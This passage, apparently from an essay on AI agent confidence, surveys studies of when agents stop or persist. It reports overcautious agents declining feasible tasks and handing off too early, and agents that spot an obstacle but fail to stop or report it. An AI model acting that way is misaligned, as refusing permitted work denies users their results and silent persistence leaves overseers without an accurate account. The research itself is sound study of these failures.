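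Models can apply a confidence cut-off set by someone else. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given level, and found that the models used their confidence to follow the instruction as the level changed. The researchers also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less often when they pushed this activity towards the pattern typical of high confidence, and more often when they pushed it the other way. Confidence can therefore affect decisions directly, at least on multiple-choice questions.

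In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user. Their stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how committed the model is to its answer. If so, a formula could correct the stated number without changing the model's behavior.

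The harness can avoid this problem by making the decision itself. When Wang and colleagues applied the break-even rule to the models' own stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 points or more. But all ten still scored below the zero they would have gotten by never answering. Their confidence was too high, so the rule let through too many wrong answers. The harness therefore has to correct the estimate before comparing it with the threshold.

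### Recognising a dead end and carrying on

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar gap in the middle of tasks. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, they gave an agent 64 tasks that it had good reason not to complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but stopped and reported the right reason in only 40.6%.

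*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to answer questions with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When the tool failed throughout, the models judged its results useless at least 97% of the time, yet most kept using it. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it went on to answer only one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

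Software agents can be just as persistent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added obstacles to repair tasks, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had seen enough evidence of this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up all 80 steps.

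These agents already had the information they needed, so a more accurate forecast might not have stopped them. Zhang and colleagues told four open models to answer after five useless results in a row, but only two followed this rule even partly. Showing the models a running count of useless results did not prompt them to stop. When the harness enforced the rule by allowing no action except answering, every model succeeded more often with the failing tool.

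Giving agents an acceptable way to stop also helped. Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, and the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, seldom used the tool. On a separate set of tasks, the harness prompted it to review its options whenever the record showed that it was stuck. The model then handed off 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%. Because a handoff in this test removed the obstacle, it also completed more repairs, 21.8% compared with 7.6% before.

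A person also needs to know where to pick up the work. A model acting as judge rated 74.1% of the handoff reports as informative enough for this. Nearly all the others described the obstacle well but were vague about what the agent had already changed or checked.

### The case for leaving optimism alone

Optimism can be useful to people. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on Time*, led some people to predict earlier finishing times than others. The earlier predictions helped people start sooner, but helped them finish sooner only when the task took a single session, not when it was longer and had several steps. Optimism may also sustain effort, since someone who expects to succeed has more reason to continue after a setback.

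In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. They therefore start projects they would otherwise have refused, and many of these turn out well because people are better at solving the difficulties than they expected. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The bamboo it depended on unexpectedly died, and the managers found other supplies.

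Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this claim on 2,062 projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). If Hirschman is right, unexpected costs should usually come with even larger unexpected benefits. This was true of only about a fifth of the projects. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower.

The test compares projects with their forecasts, so the other four fifths were not necessarily mistakes. A project that was forecast to cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits is still worthwhile if it costs $140 million and brings $180 million. But an accurate forecast would also have justified that project, so the optimism was unnecessary.

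Neither benefit is a strong reason to leave an agent's forecasts too high. The harness starts the agent, and a developer can set the agent's effort separately, through the step limit, the reasoning allowance or an instruction to keep trying. An agent might give up sooner if it sees a forecast of a 35% chance of success, but the harness can get the forecast in a separate session and not show it to the agent doing the work.

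Hirschman's argument is also weaker when the forecast comes from a measured success rate, because that rate already includes the times the agent found an unexpected solution. If failure is cheap, a task is worth trying even when the estimated chance of success is low. When success is worth $100 and a failed attempt costs $1 in tokens, the break-even chance is about 1%.

### When the correction goes too far

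An agent that is too cautious refuses work it could have done. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues used an automated search to improve an agent's harness for retail customer service. When the search rewarded only correct stopping, the agent's success on new, feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%, and it didn't get better at stopping on new tasks that had an obstacle. When the search also rewarded completed tasks, the agent still solved 59.4% of the feasible ones. These percentages are rough because they come from only 32 tasks, each attempted once.

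The handoff tool sometimes made agents stop too early. In ten runs, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Too much caution is also harder to detect than too little. If an agent attempts a task and fails, the log records the failure and later forecasts can account for it, but if it declines a task it could have done, there is no outcome with which to correct the low forecast. If failures have only minor consequences, the harness can have the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it would otherwise decline, say one in twenty, to see how many it completes.

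Padding a time estimate can make the work take longer. In 1955, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson observed that work expands to fill the time available, and three small models did something similar in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Whether the prompt gave them a limit of eight actions or sixteen, they usually answered on the last one allowed. With the higher limit, they made about twice as many calls to the failing tool but got no more answers right. When the harness enforced the five-result rule, they answered at the same point under both limits. A person who needs a margin for delays can therefore add it to their own schedule and leave the agent's limit unchanged.
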